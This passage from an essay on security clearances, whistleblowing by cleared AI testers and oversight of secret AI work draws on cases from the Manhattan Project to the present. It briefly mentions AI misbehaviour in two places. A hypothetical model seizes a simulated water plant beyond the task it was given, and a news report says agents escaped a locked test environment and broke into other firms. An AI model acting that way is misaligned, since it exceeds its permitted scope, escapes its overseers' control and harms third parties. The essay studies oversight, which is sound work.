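| *Mowery* (2022) | The CIA's decision to stop processing an applicant after a psychological evaluation, allegedly because of his religion | No |
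| *Lee* (2024) | The basis for revoking an employee's clearance, which he said was unconstitutional | No |
| *Gonzales* (2026) | A finding that a guard at a nuclear facility was unfit for duty | Yes, because it was not a judgment about access to secrets |

Under this distinction, an official who revokes a critic's clearance overnight may have to defend the decision in court, while one who has adjudicators assemble a file, send a statement of reasons and hold a hearing may not, even if the motive is the same. If Oppenheimer had sued under today's rules, judges could probably have considered the wiretaps but not the board's view of his enthusiasm.

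### The revocations of 2025

President Trump bypassed the usual process. From his first day back in office, he and his officials revoked or suspended the security clearances of people they listed by name, often publicly.

| Date in 2025 | Who lost access | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 49 former intelligence officials and John Bolton, a former national security adviser | The officials' letter about Hunter Biden's laptop before the 2020 election; sensitive material in Bolton's memoir |
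| 25 February | Covington & Burling staff who had helped Jack Smith, the prosecutor who charged Trump | A review of their part in "weaponization" of the courts |
| March and April | Staff of Perkins Coie and other law firms | Mainly the firms' clients, cases and hires |
| 22 March | Mark Zaid and 14 others, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris | Access was "no longer in the national interest" |
| 9 April | Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency, and staff of SentinelOne, where he worked | Krebs's alleged abuse of office and censorship |
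| August | 37 current and former officials | Alleged politicisation or leaking of intelligence |

Some of these grounds would be legitimate if officials could prove them, since leaking intelligence is a good reason to lose a clearance. The action against SentinelOne is the most relevant to AI companies. The president suspended access for people at the private security firm, pending a review, because of what one colleague had allegedly done in government. Cleared staff whom an AI company lends to the government could lose access in the same way if one of the company's executives annoyed the White House.

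### Mark Zaid's case

Mark Zaid is a lawyer who represents intelligence officers and other government employees. In 2019 he advised the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called him a "sleazeball" and suggested that he should face a lawsuit, "maybe for treason". In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke the security clearance Zaid had held for more than 20 years.

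The government admitted that no agency had assessed Zaid individually before revoking his clearance, but argued that the court could not review the decision at all. Judge Ali disagreed on 23 December 2025, because Zaid was asking for the same process as everyone else, not for a ruling on whether he was trustworthy.

Ali found that the government had revoked Zaid's clearance solely because of his work for whistleblowers and other clients who opposed it. He concluded that Zaid would probably succeed in showing violations of free speech, due process and his clients' right to a lawyer. The due process claim depended on Zaid both being unable to practise his specialty and having his reputation publicly damaged by officials, so losing a clearance without the public damage might not have been enough.

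Ali also rejected the government's attempt to treat "national interest" as a security finding. Trump's memorandum did not mention national security, and its standard was so vague that people with clearances could not know what to avoid. The memorandum also told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which made it hard to argue that Trump had set aside the usual procedures.

Ali stopped the government from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid, but left agencies free to suspend or revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons through the ordinary process. The order did not directly help the other 14 people on the list. The government told the court that it would comply while appealing, and left open the possibility of a new revocation, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. Zaid had his access back in January 2026.

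Four district judges had struck down Trump's orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, and on 14 May 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington heard those cases alongside Zaid's. Paul Clement, representing the firms, contrasted the president's "blunderbuss" approach with the 13-step individual analysis that officials usually conduct (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026). The government's lawyer argued that a president could revoke a clearance because of race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026).

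The government had taken a milder position in *Egan* itself. In its 1987 brief to the Supreme Court, it accepted that the employment board could find a clearance decision invalid if the employee had not received the notice, reasons and chance to respond that the agency's rules guaranteed.

The appeals court had apparently not ruled by 19 November 2026. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that Clement was still predicting then what might follow a split decision. Ali's preliminary ruling is therefore the latest in Zaid's case.

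Officials have continued to announce revocations without the usual notice. On 7 August 2026 a Pentagon spokesman posted that Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, had lost his access for disclosing classified information about Air Force One. Kendall denies it and says his criticism of Trump could explain the decision. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not told his lawyer, Zaid, what the classified information was. Disclosing secrets would justify revoking a clearance, but without details Kendall cannot disprove the accusation and outsiders cannot tell whether it is true.

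### The removal of CAISI's director

Collin Burns's removal from CAISI might look like these cases, but there is much less public evidence about it. The only established fact is that the Commerce Department replaced him within days of choosing him. Accounts of how he left conflict, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an AP story, describes the director as "hired and then fired within days".

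The claim that he was removed because of the feud with Anthropic rests on unnamed officials in the Hindustan Times report, who "felt" that the feud explained it. They may have been right, but none of them claimed in the report to have made the decision or seen an order that gave the reason.

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain on national security grounds, and a divided appeals court upheld the exclusion in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. But a security ruling about a company's products is not a finding about its former researchers.

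Nobody has reported that Burns was removed because of a clearance decision or that he failed a background check. So far the case is evidence of political control over an appointment, and it would be wrong to count it as an abuse of vetting.

This distinction may not have helped Burns much. The government must provide a statement of reasons when it revokes a clearance, but it can usually drop a new director with little explanation. Career staff often have more protection. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that intelligence agencies trying to dismiss officers over temporary diversity assignments had to let them seek reassignment or appeal. The agencies' own regulations gave the officers those rights even though the order came from the top, according to Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. In November the full court declined to rehear the case.

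### May elected leaders choose whom they trust?

There is a serious case for letting a president decide who has access to government secrets. Voters elect him to run the government, and he answers to them if secrets leak. Judges see only part of the intelligence and do not bear the consequences of a mistake. Former officials usually have no need for the government's secrets. Presidents of both parties have acted on this view. In 2021 Biden said that Trump should not receive intelligence briefings, citing his erratic behaviour.

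A president also needs senior staff to do more than keep secrets. The director of CAISI helps shape policy towards AI companies, and a president could reasonably want someone who shares his approach. If he thinks a former Anthropic researcher will undermine it, he can pick someone else without showing that the researcher is a security risk.

The government's lawyer told the appeals court that people who dislike a president's clearance decisions can turn to impeachment, elections or Congress, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked him what would happen if a Democratic president revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. He agreed that no court could review that decision.

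That answer shows why the argument is weak. Elections are a poor remedy for one engineer who loses her career, since few voters will ever hear of her. A president who only wants different advisers also has a simpler option, which the physicist Isidor Rabi described to Oppenheimer's board: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." The AEC could have let Oppenheimer's contract run out the next day. By revoking his clearance instead, it told every other employer that he was a risk and warned every other scientist that they could be punished for giving unwelcome advice.

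The argument is also much stronger for a director than for a technician. A tester who measures whether a model can break into a power company's network should get the same result whatever she thinks of the president. If she fears for her clearance, she may be tempted to soften a result he won't like.

### Telling a security judgment from a political one

Suppose Mira has worked for two years as a tester with a security clearance. She publishes an article that contains no secrets and argues that the armed forces should not let AI choose targets. Two months later, her agency suspends her clearance, citing her husband's relatives in Brazil. Foreign influence is a legitimate concern under the written guidelines, so the stated reason alone does not show whether she is being punished for the article.

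It matters whether anything besides her opinion has changed. If her brother-in-law has just joined a foreign intelligence service, the agency has a good reason to act. If he is still the bus driver she listed on her first form, her case resembles that of Oppenheimer, whom officials punished for facts they had already accepted.

An investigator should also find out who raised the concern. The agency's case is stronger if the concern came from a continuous vetting alert, or from a routine review by an adjudicator who had never heard of the article, than if it came from a call by a political appointee who had just read it.

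The agency's treatment of Mira's colleagues may be the best evidence. If other testers with similar families have kept their clearances and the only difference is that they published nothing, the agency needs a very good explanation. Mira could not easily get this information, so an inspector general or a court would have to ask for it.

A real security risk should also remain after an apology. Trump withdrew an order against the law firm Paul Weiss within a week of issuing it, after the firm agreed to do $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported. If officials offered to restore Mira's access in return for a retraction, that would be strong evidence that they did not believe her in-laws were dangerous.

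The agency should give the researcher specific reasons for its decision and let her answer them in front of someone who did not make it. If it refuses, as in Zaid's case, that is a bad sign, but a hearing does not prove that the agency acted in good faith.

Officials may have both a sound reason and a bad motive. In free speech cases, American courts ask whether the officials would have taken the same action for the legitimate reason alone. For Mira, the question is whether the agency would have suspended her if she had written nothing.

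Opinions are sometimes relevant to security. If Mira had written that she would publish classified test results whenever she thought the public deserved to see them, an adjudicator could fairly treat that as evidence that she might. An article opposing AI targeting is not evidence of that kind, even if it embarrasses the people who run the programme.

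## What can a cleared researcher do who thinks the work is dangerous or unlawful?

A cleared researcher could argue against AI targeting without revealing a secret. An objection that rests on classified facts is much harder to raise, because she may discuss those facts only with people the government has authorised to hear them. American law now names several such people and forbids agencies to punish researchers for going to them. But the officials she complains about can often delay her complaint, and the law protects her better when someone has hidden a danger than when officials simply think the danger is smaller than she does. In 1945, well over a hundred of the scientists who built the atomic bomb objected without any such protection.

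### Dissent in the Manhattan Project

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote a report for the government committee that was considering what to do with the bomb. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, urged the government to show the weapon to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They expected a surprise attack to start an arms race and to make other governments distrust any American plan for controlling the bomb. They also thought that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. (The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs.)

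The scientists were able to write this despite the secrecy. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, wanted them to take part in the decision and had briefed them on the committee's work, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Four senior scientists who advised the committee, including Compton and Oppenheimer, rejected a demonstration because they could not think of one likely to end the war. The writers therefore got an answer from people competent to judge, but not from the president.

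The scientists who wrote the Franck Report could not put their case to the public, because the report was a secret document with a warning about the Espionage Act on its first page. One of them, Eugene Rabinowitch, asked to publish it in January 1946, and Army censors demanded eight changes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, found that some of the changes protected technical information, such as American interest in thorium, but others removed purely political remarks. In one deleted sentence, the scientists feared that a surprise attack might lead other nations to see America as "a nascent Germany" (Wellerstein is not quite sure of the word "nascent").

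Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, next tried to reach the president. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final version, dated 17 July. The signers included well-known physicists such as Eugene Wigner, but also biologists, junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted about 152 signatures across three versions in the archives, including his own from when he was a young scientist at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee.

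Secrecy limited who could sign Szilard's petition. The Army told workers only what their own tasks required, so many did not know they were helping to make a bomb. At Oak Ridge, officers stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that the project had a usable weapon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it. The officers' concern was reasonable, since a leaked copy could have warned Japan of an atomic attack.

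Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, and he gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to General Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to the Secretary of War's office on 1 August, where an aide put it in the secret file. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Gest found no evidence that Truman ever saw the petition. In a memorandum the following year, an Army captain explained that officials had seen no useful purpose in sending it to the White House. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been able to express their views through the four advisers.

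Nichols assured Groves in his covering letter that the scientists generally supported the plans for using the bomb. He relied on a secret ballot of about 150 Chicago scientists, whose organiser reported the results to Compton in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945). Of those who voted, 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. Another 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Nichols later added these together and reported that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. But a further 26% wanted a demonstration in America, so he could equally have reported that 72% wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use. The two summaries would have given Truman very different impressions of the scientists' views.

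After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it reclassified as Secret. An officer explained in a letter that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The letter was also stamped Secret. The petition stayed classified until the late 1950s.

In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), dated 4 July, Szilard told colleagues that they could speak up without the risks Germans had faced under the Nazis, though they might displease the people in charge. On the same day, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence that Szilard had revealed secrets at a meeting in 1943 (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, Groves, 1945). Groves never found enough to prosecute Szilard.

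The petition's junior signers were more exposed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few of them continued in weapons work after the war, because many could not get a clearance and others did not want to make more bombs. Officials also drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents alongside the petition, concludes that officials used them for retaliation. He may be right, but thousands of people left the project when the war ended, and the lists do not show who left because they had signed.

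Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the bomb project because he feared a German bomb. He resigned in late 1944, when it was clear that Germany would not have one. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes how security officers showed his superior, James Chadwick, a thick dossier that accused Rotblat of being a spy. They let him leave but told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to a summary on Digital Commonwealth of a later interview. The museum that holds *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Nobody can know whether others would have left too if he had been free to explain his reasons.

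### A test result that officials never see

Suppose Mira has her clearance and now tests models for an American intelligence agency. A company has submitted a new model for the 30-day period of classified testing. In nine of Mira's 20 trials, the model takes control of a simulated water plant, and in two of those she had asked it only to look for faults. Her team leader leaves this out of his report to the White House officials who will decide whether federal agencies may use the model. He thinks her simulation was unrealistic, but she thinks the result is the most important fact for the officials' decision.

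A cleared researcher who thinks the work is dangerous or unlawful should first tell her supervisor in writing, on a system approved for classified material. A record of what he knew, and when, will matter if anyone investigates later. If he does nothing, she can go to his superiors, up to the head of the agency.

Mira's complaint to any of these people can be a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing to a recipient named in law. Her employer may not retaliate against her for making one. For intelligence employees, the complaint must concern something they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or regulation, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Mira therefore does not have to show that anyone broke the law. A warning that a particular model can take over a particular kind of water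 plant is probably specific enough, but a general fear that the government is adopting AI too quickly is not.

The law protects a researcher's job even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief is reasonable. But the team leader can listen to her and still leave her result out of the report without breaking any rule, provided he does not punish her.

### The inspector general

Mira can also go to an inspector general, an official who investigates waste, crime and abuse inside an agency. Her agency has one, and another covers the intelligence agencies as a whole. An inspector general can demand the test records and question the team leader under oath.

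An inspector general can examine a danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law, but would probably find Mira's case easier if the team leader had deleted records or lied about them. Few inspectors general employ people who could judge whether a simulated water plant is realistic. If the dispute is about the simulation's realism, the office may decide to leave the matter to the experts and close the file.

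Several people could stop the complaint at this stage. The inspector general can decline to investigate. To protect vital national security interests, the director of national intelligence can halt an investigation by the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, but must tell Congress why. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Even an inspector general who agrees with Mira can only recommend that the agency correct its report.

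If Mira worked for CAISI, the ordinary whistleblower law for civil servants would apply, because CAISI is not an intelligence agency. She could take classified information to the Commerce Department's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles such complaints. She could also take it directly to Congress, but only if an agency outside the intelligence community had classified it and it revealed no intelligence sources or methods. Details of a test based on intelligence about foreign hackers would probably not qualify.

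### The "urgent concern" route to Congress

Since 1998, intelligence employees have had a procedure for reporting secret matters to Congress, provided the complaint raises an "urgent concern". This broadly means a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, or a false statement to Congress about such an activity. Congress expressly excluded "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters".

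Mira's best argument is that hiding a serious test result from decision-makers is a serious problem in how the agency works. Her case would be much stronger if the agency had told a congressional committee that the tests found nothing alarming. If the White House officials had read her result and approved the model anyway, she would have little more than a policy disagreement, however dangerous she thought the model was.

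The researcher first takes her complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency head or the director of national intelligence has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If it does not, she may still approach the committees, but must first get the director's instructions on how to do so securely. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* points out that a director can therefore stall a complaint by not issuing instructions.

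These deadlines are short by government standards, but they can run past the end of a model's testing period. If Mira found the problem on the tenth day of the 30-day testing period and complained at once, Congress might not receive her complaint until day 31, even if every official met their deadline.

The government might also argue that testing a company's model is not an intelligence activity. It made a similar argument in 2019 about a complaint concerning President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. The acting director held the complaint back until public pressure forced its release, about six weeks after the complainant filed it. ODNI (2026) has since attacked the inspector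 general's finding for relying on second-hand evidence. That objection concerns the complaint's quality but does not explain why officials should have kept Congress from judging it.

A more recent complaint took far longer to reach Congress. In May 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had withheld classified information for political reasons, and made a separate allegation about another agency. The acting inspector general found the allegation against Gabbard not credible and could not reach a conclusion on the other. Eight senior members of Congress first saw the complaint on 2 February 2026, nearly nine months later. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) published Gabbard's explanation that her acting general counsel had never told her she still had to provide security guidance.

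Warner said the law required officials to send such a complaint to Congress within 21 days, according to Newsday (2026). That deadline normally applies to complaints that an inspector general finds credible, so it may not have applied here. But the complainant had a right to instructions on how to contact the committees, and Warner wrote in his letter that the complainant still had not received any in late February. Gabbard's office denied holding up the complaint, according to PBS's *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*.

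Officials heavily redacted the complaint before lawmakers received it. The lawmakers asked for the underlying intelligence report, but Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, which usually protects a president's discussions with advisers. The complaint may well have had no merit, but Gabbard controlled the security guidance for a complaint about her own conduct. An official accused of hiding a test result could have the same control.

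### If the agency takes her clearance

Suppose the agency suspends Mira's clearance three weeks after she complains, because of her husband's relatives in Brazil. Courts generally will not reconsider that kind of judgment, so her protection comes mainly from officials inside the government.

President Obama banned retaliation through security clearances in a 2012 directive, and Congress put a similar ban into law in 2014. Mira can appeal within her agency if she thinks officials suspended or revoked her clearance because of a protected disclosure. She has to show that the disclosure contributed to their decision. As in free speech cases, the agency can defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. The timing is good evidence for Mira, but the agency will usually hold most of the documents.

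If she loses, she can ask the inspector general for the intelligence agencies to convene a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend that the agency restore her job and clearance, pay her lost salary and legal costs, and compensate her for other harm, up to $300,000, but the head of the agency can refuse. Congress did not give her a right to sue over the merits of the clearance decision.

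These protections cover reports of dangers to public safety as well as illegal acts, but only if Mira went to the right people. If she described the test to a friend at CAISI who had the same clearance but did not need to know about it, the agency could treat that as a security violation. She can hire a lawyer, but she needs the government's approval to show the lawyer the result, so she may have to get advice without describing the most important part of her case.

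### What happens if she goes public

Before Mira saw any classified information, she signed a non-disclosure agreement that binds her for life. Her SCI agreement also requires pre-publication review, which means she must submit writings related to her classified work for official approval, even if she believes they contain no secrets. Her article on AI targeting would probably have needed approval. Reviewers may remove classified information but not opinions, though delay can have much the same effect as a ban if they take four months to review an article about a decision due next month.

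The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Snepp v. United States*. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review his agreement required. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the court still ruled that he had broken his agreement and had to hand over everything he earned from the book. If Mira published a book about AI testing without approval, she could lose all the proceeds, even if it revealed nothing secret.

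Revealing the test result itself could be a crime. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it illegal to give national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, if the person giving it has reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison. The Act covers people who tell a newspaper as well as those who sell secrets to a foreign government, and American courts have not accepted the defence that publication served the public interest. In 2018, Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, was sentenced to five years and three months in prison for sending a news website one classified report about Russian attempts to interfere in the 2016 election.

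Mira could resign and say publicly that she was concerned about how the government tests AI. She would be freer than Rotblat was to explain her reasons, but she could not mention the water plant. Officials could reply that she had misunderstood the tests, and she could not publish the evidence that might prove them wrong.

If the result were unclassified and she worked at CAISI, civil service law could protect her even if she told a newspaper about a substantial danger. It would not protect her if another law specifically barred the disclosure, as one might if the disclosure included the company's trade secrets. The decision to classify a result therefore also largely determines whether a tester can lawfully warn the public about it.

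### Britain's Official Secrets Act

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 is stricter than the Espionage Act on people who do intelligence work, but its penalties are lighter. Members of the intelligence services, and anyone else a minister has notified in writing that they are covered, commit a crime if they reveal anything about their intelligence work without permission, however harmless it is. For most other civil servants, prosecutors have to show that a disclosure was damaging. The usual maximum sentence is two years for each offence.

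UK AISI belongs to a civilian department, so most of its testers are presumably in the second group unless a minister has notified them. A tester who revealed that a model had failed a classified defence test could argue that the disclosure did no damage, but not that the public needed to know.

In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that the Official Secrets Act 1989 contains no public interest defence. The case concerned David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper and accused the service of misconduct. The judges thought the lack of such a defence was compatible with freedom of expression because Shayler could have gone to the police, ministers or an official counsellor for intelligence staff. He could also have asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. He had done none of these things, and he received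 a six-month prison sentence.

The ruling is persuasive only if those alternatives work. The judges had little evidence on whether officials would have taken Shayler seriously, and they largely assumed that officials would act properly. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended adding a public interest defence and creating an independent commissioner to receive complaints. Parliament did neither when it passed the National Security Act in 2023.

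### What company researchers could do in July 2026

Researchers at AI companies can say much more than cleared researchers can. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of several leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development if necessary. More than 1,200 people signed the statement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

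The statement had about eight times as many signatures as Gest found on Szilard's petitions, and the public could read it on the day it appeared. If OpenAI's agents had escaped during a classified government test, the testers could not have mentioned it in an open letter.

But the statement did little to challenge the AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and the signers did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reports. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the boss has also signed. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved as *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

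An earlier letter is better evidence that company staff can disagree with their employers in public. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of their AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The employees were arguing about company policies that were already in the news. Publishing an internal test result would have been much riskier, because AI companies also use non-disclosure agreements.

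In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report dangerous or unlawful work to the government. Grassley argued that companies' non-disclosure and severance agreements discourage staff from speaking to Congress or federal agencies, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Twenty-two groups have written in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But it was still in the Senate's health, education and labour committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, so it does not yet protect anyone.

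The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect employees who report security failures that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, as well as violations of federal law. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department, a regulator or their own managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and twice the lost pay.

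The bill would not protect an open letter or an interview with a journalist. It also would not help Mira much, because it is written for people who work for AI companies and she works for the government. An Anthropic researcher who held a clearance and helped with a classified test would still have to keep the result within authorised channels. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already protects some company safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but a state cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

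### Should dissent stay behind closed doors?

There is a strong case for making cleared researchers use closed channels. Mira has only some of the relevant information. The method she used to attack the water plant may have come from an informant inside a foreign hacking group, who could be killed if the group recognised it in a newspaper. Other officials may already have told the company about the flaw and be waiting for the company to fix it. And if Mira is right about the danger, publishing the details could help someone carry out the attack.

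The number of people with clearances makes this more serious. If each of the roughly four million could publish a secret whenever they thought the public needed it, and only one in 10,000 made a bad decision each year, there would be 400 harmful disclosures a year, most of them by people who meant well. A government could not then promise foreign informants or AI companies that their secrets were safe.

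This argument assumes that the officials who receive complaints through the closed channel will listen. The evidence is thin, partly because the complaints are secret, but what exists is discouraging. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unpublished review of 190 retaliation complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had sided with the whistleblower in one case, which took 742 days. Many of the other complaints may have been weak, and the count does not show what happened to the whistleblowers' original concerns. Still, few researchers would risk a career on a success rate of about 0.5%.

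The case of Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, is closer to Mira's because it began with a technical dispute. He thought the agency had rejected a cheap surveillance system with good privacy protections in favour of an expensive one that did not work. Three former colleagues and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in 2002, and Drake helped the investigators. In 2004 the investigators largely confirmed the complaint in a report that stayed secret for years. Drake later spoke to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but their case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

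Drake was prosecuted after he contacted the reporter, so his case does not show that the government punished him for using official channels. But the FBI had also searched the homes of the people who made the original complaint, none of whom were charged. Other employees could reasonably conclude that saying nothing was safer. Some might decide to go straight to the press, which would be worse for secrecy than a working complaints system.

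The system is weakest at handling honest disagreements about danger, which are likely to be common in AI testing because nobody yet knows how well a simulation predicts what a model will do in real life. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power in the United States, has a procedure for disputes like this. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion" without accusing a manager of a crime. A panel of people who did not take part in the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can appeal.

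An AI testing team could do the same in secret, with cleared reviewers from another agency and a limit of a few days. It could also require the team leader to attach any tester's written dissent to the report, unedited, so that the officials deciding about the model read both. Mira's team leader could still explain why he thinks her simulation is unrealistic, but he could not keep her result from the White House the way officials kept Szilard's petition from Truman in 1945.

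## Who can check AI work that is secret?

Requiring a team leader to attach dissent to his report helps only if the officials who read it want to hear about problems. If they don't, someone outside the agency has to be able to check the work. In the United States, that could be a committee of Congress, an auditor, a judge or a member of the public who requests documents. Secrecy limits all of them, and so does a shortage of people who can tell a good test of an AI model from a bad one.

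### Who may look, and what they understand

| Who checks | Who needs a clearance | Technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and defence committees of Congress | Their aides, but not the members | A few technical aides among many lawyers and policy specialists |
| A small group of congressional leaders | Any aide they may bring, often none | Usually none |
| Inspectors general | Everyone working on the case | Strong in law and auditing, thin in AI |
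| GAO | Auditors who see classified records | Some engineers and computer scientists |
| Courts | Lawyers and court staff, but not federal judges | Whatever experts the two sides call |
| Information requests | Nobody | Whatever the requester has |

Members of Congress can receive secrets without vetting because of their office, although their committee seats largely determine which secrets they see. By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. CAISI is not an intelligence agency, so it answers mainly to the science and commerce committees, which handle few secrets. If the government moved model testing to the National Security Agency, the intelligence committees would oversee it instead. They have more staff with security clearances, but not necessarily more people who understand AI.

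A legislative committee can learn a lot about secret work if it has cleared staff, time and a majority that wants answers. Senate intelligence committee staff searched about six million pages on the CIA's treatment of prisoners after 2001 and found that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, more than five years after it began. At that pace, a review of tests on a 2026 AI model would be published in 2032.

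For covert action (secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge), the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. The Bush administration gave similarly narrow briefings on a programme that collected some Americans' communications without warrants. Senator Jay Rockefeller attended one, and in July 2003 he wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer.

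Special access programmes can have equally few overseers. The Pentagon must report on them every year to the armed services committees and the defence subcommittees that control spending. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can waive the full report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each of these four panels, which again makes eight people. An AI project with thousands of staff could in principle be overseen by eight people who had never trained a model.

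GAO has more of the right skills, because it set up a science and technology team in 2019 and has audited secret weapons programmes for decades. It has less legal power to obtain records that concern intelligence or belong to the White House. It cannot sue for records that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and in 2002 a judge dismissed its lawsuit for the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force. GAO could therefore examine CAISI much more easily while CAISI remained in the Commerce Department.

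Judges depend on someone bringing a case, and the government can ask them to exclude secret evidence altogether. The Supreme Court approved this "state secrets privilege" in 1953, after the widows of three civilian engineers sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber. The government refused to produce the accident report because it might reveal secret equipment, and the justices accepted this without reading it. An engineer's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. It described maintenance failures and contained little, if anything, about the secret equipment. (A later court declined to find that the government had committed fraud.)

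Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts properly classified information. If an agency refuses, the requester can sue, and a judge may read the records in private. In national security cases, judges usually defer to officials' predictions about the harm publication would do.

### The radiation experiments

In April 1945 doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into Ebb Cade, a construction worker who was in hospital at Oak Ridge after a car accident. By July 1947 government-funded doctors had injected 18 people with plutonium to learn how fast the body excretes it, to help protect the workers who handled it. There is evidence that at most one of the 18 gave anything like informed consent.

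President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, in January 1994. In its *Final Report* (1995), the committee counted nearly 4,000 experiments that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers that probably harmed nobody.

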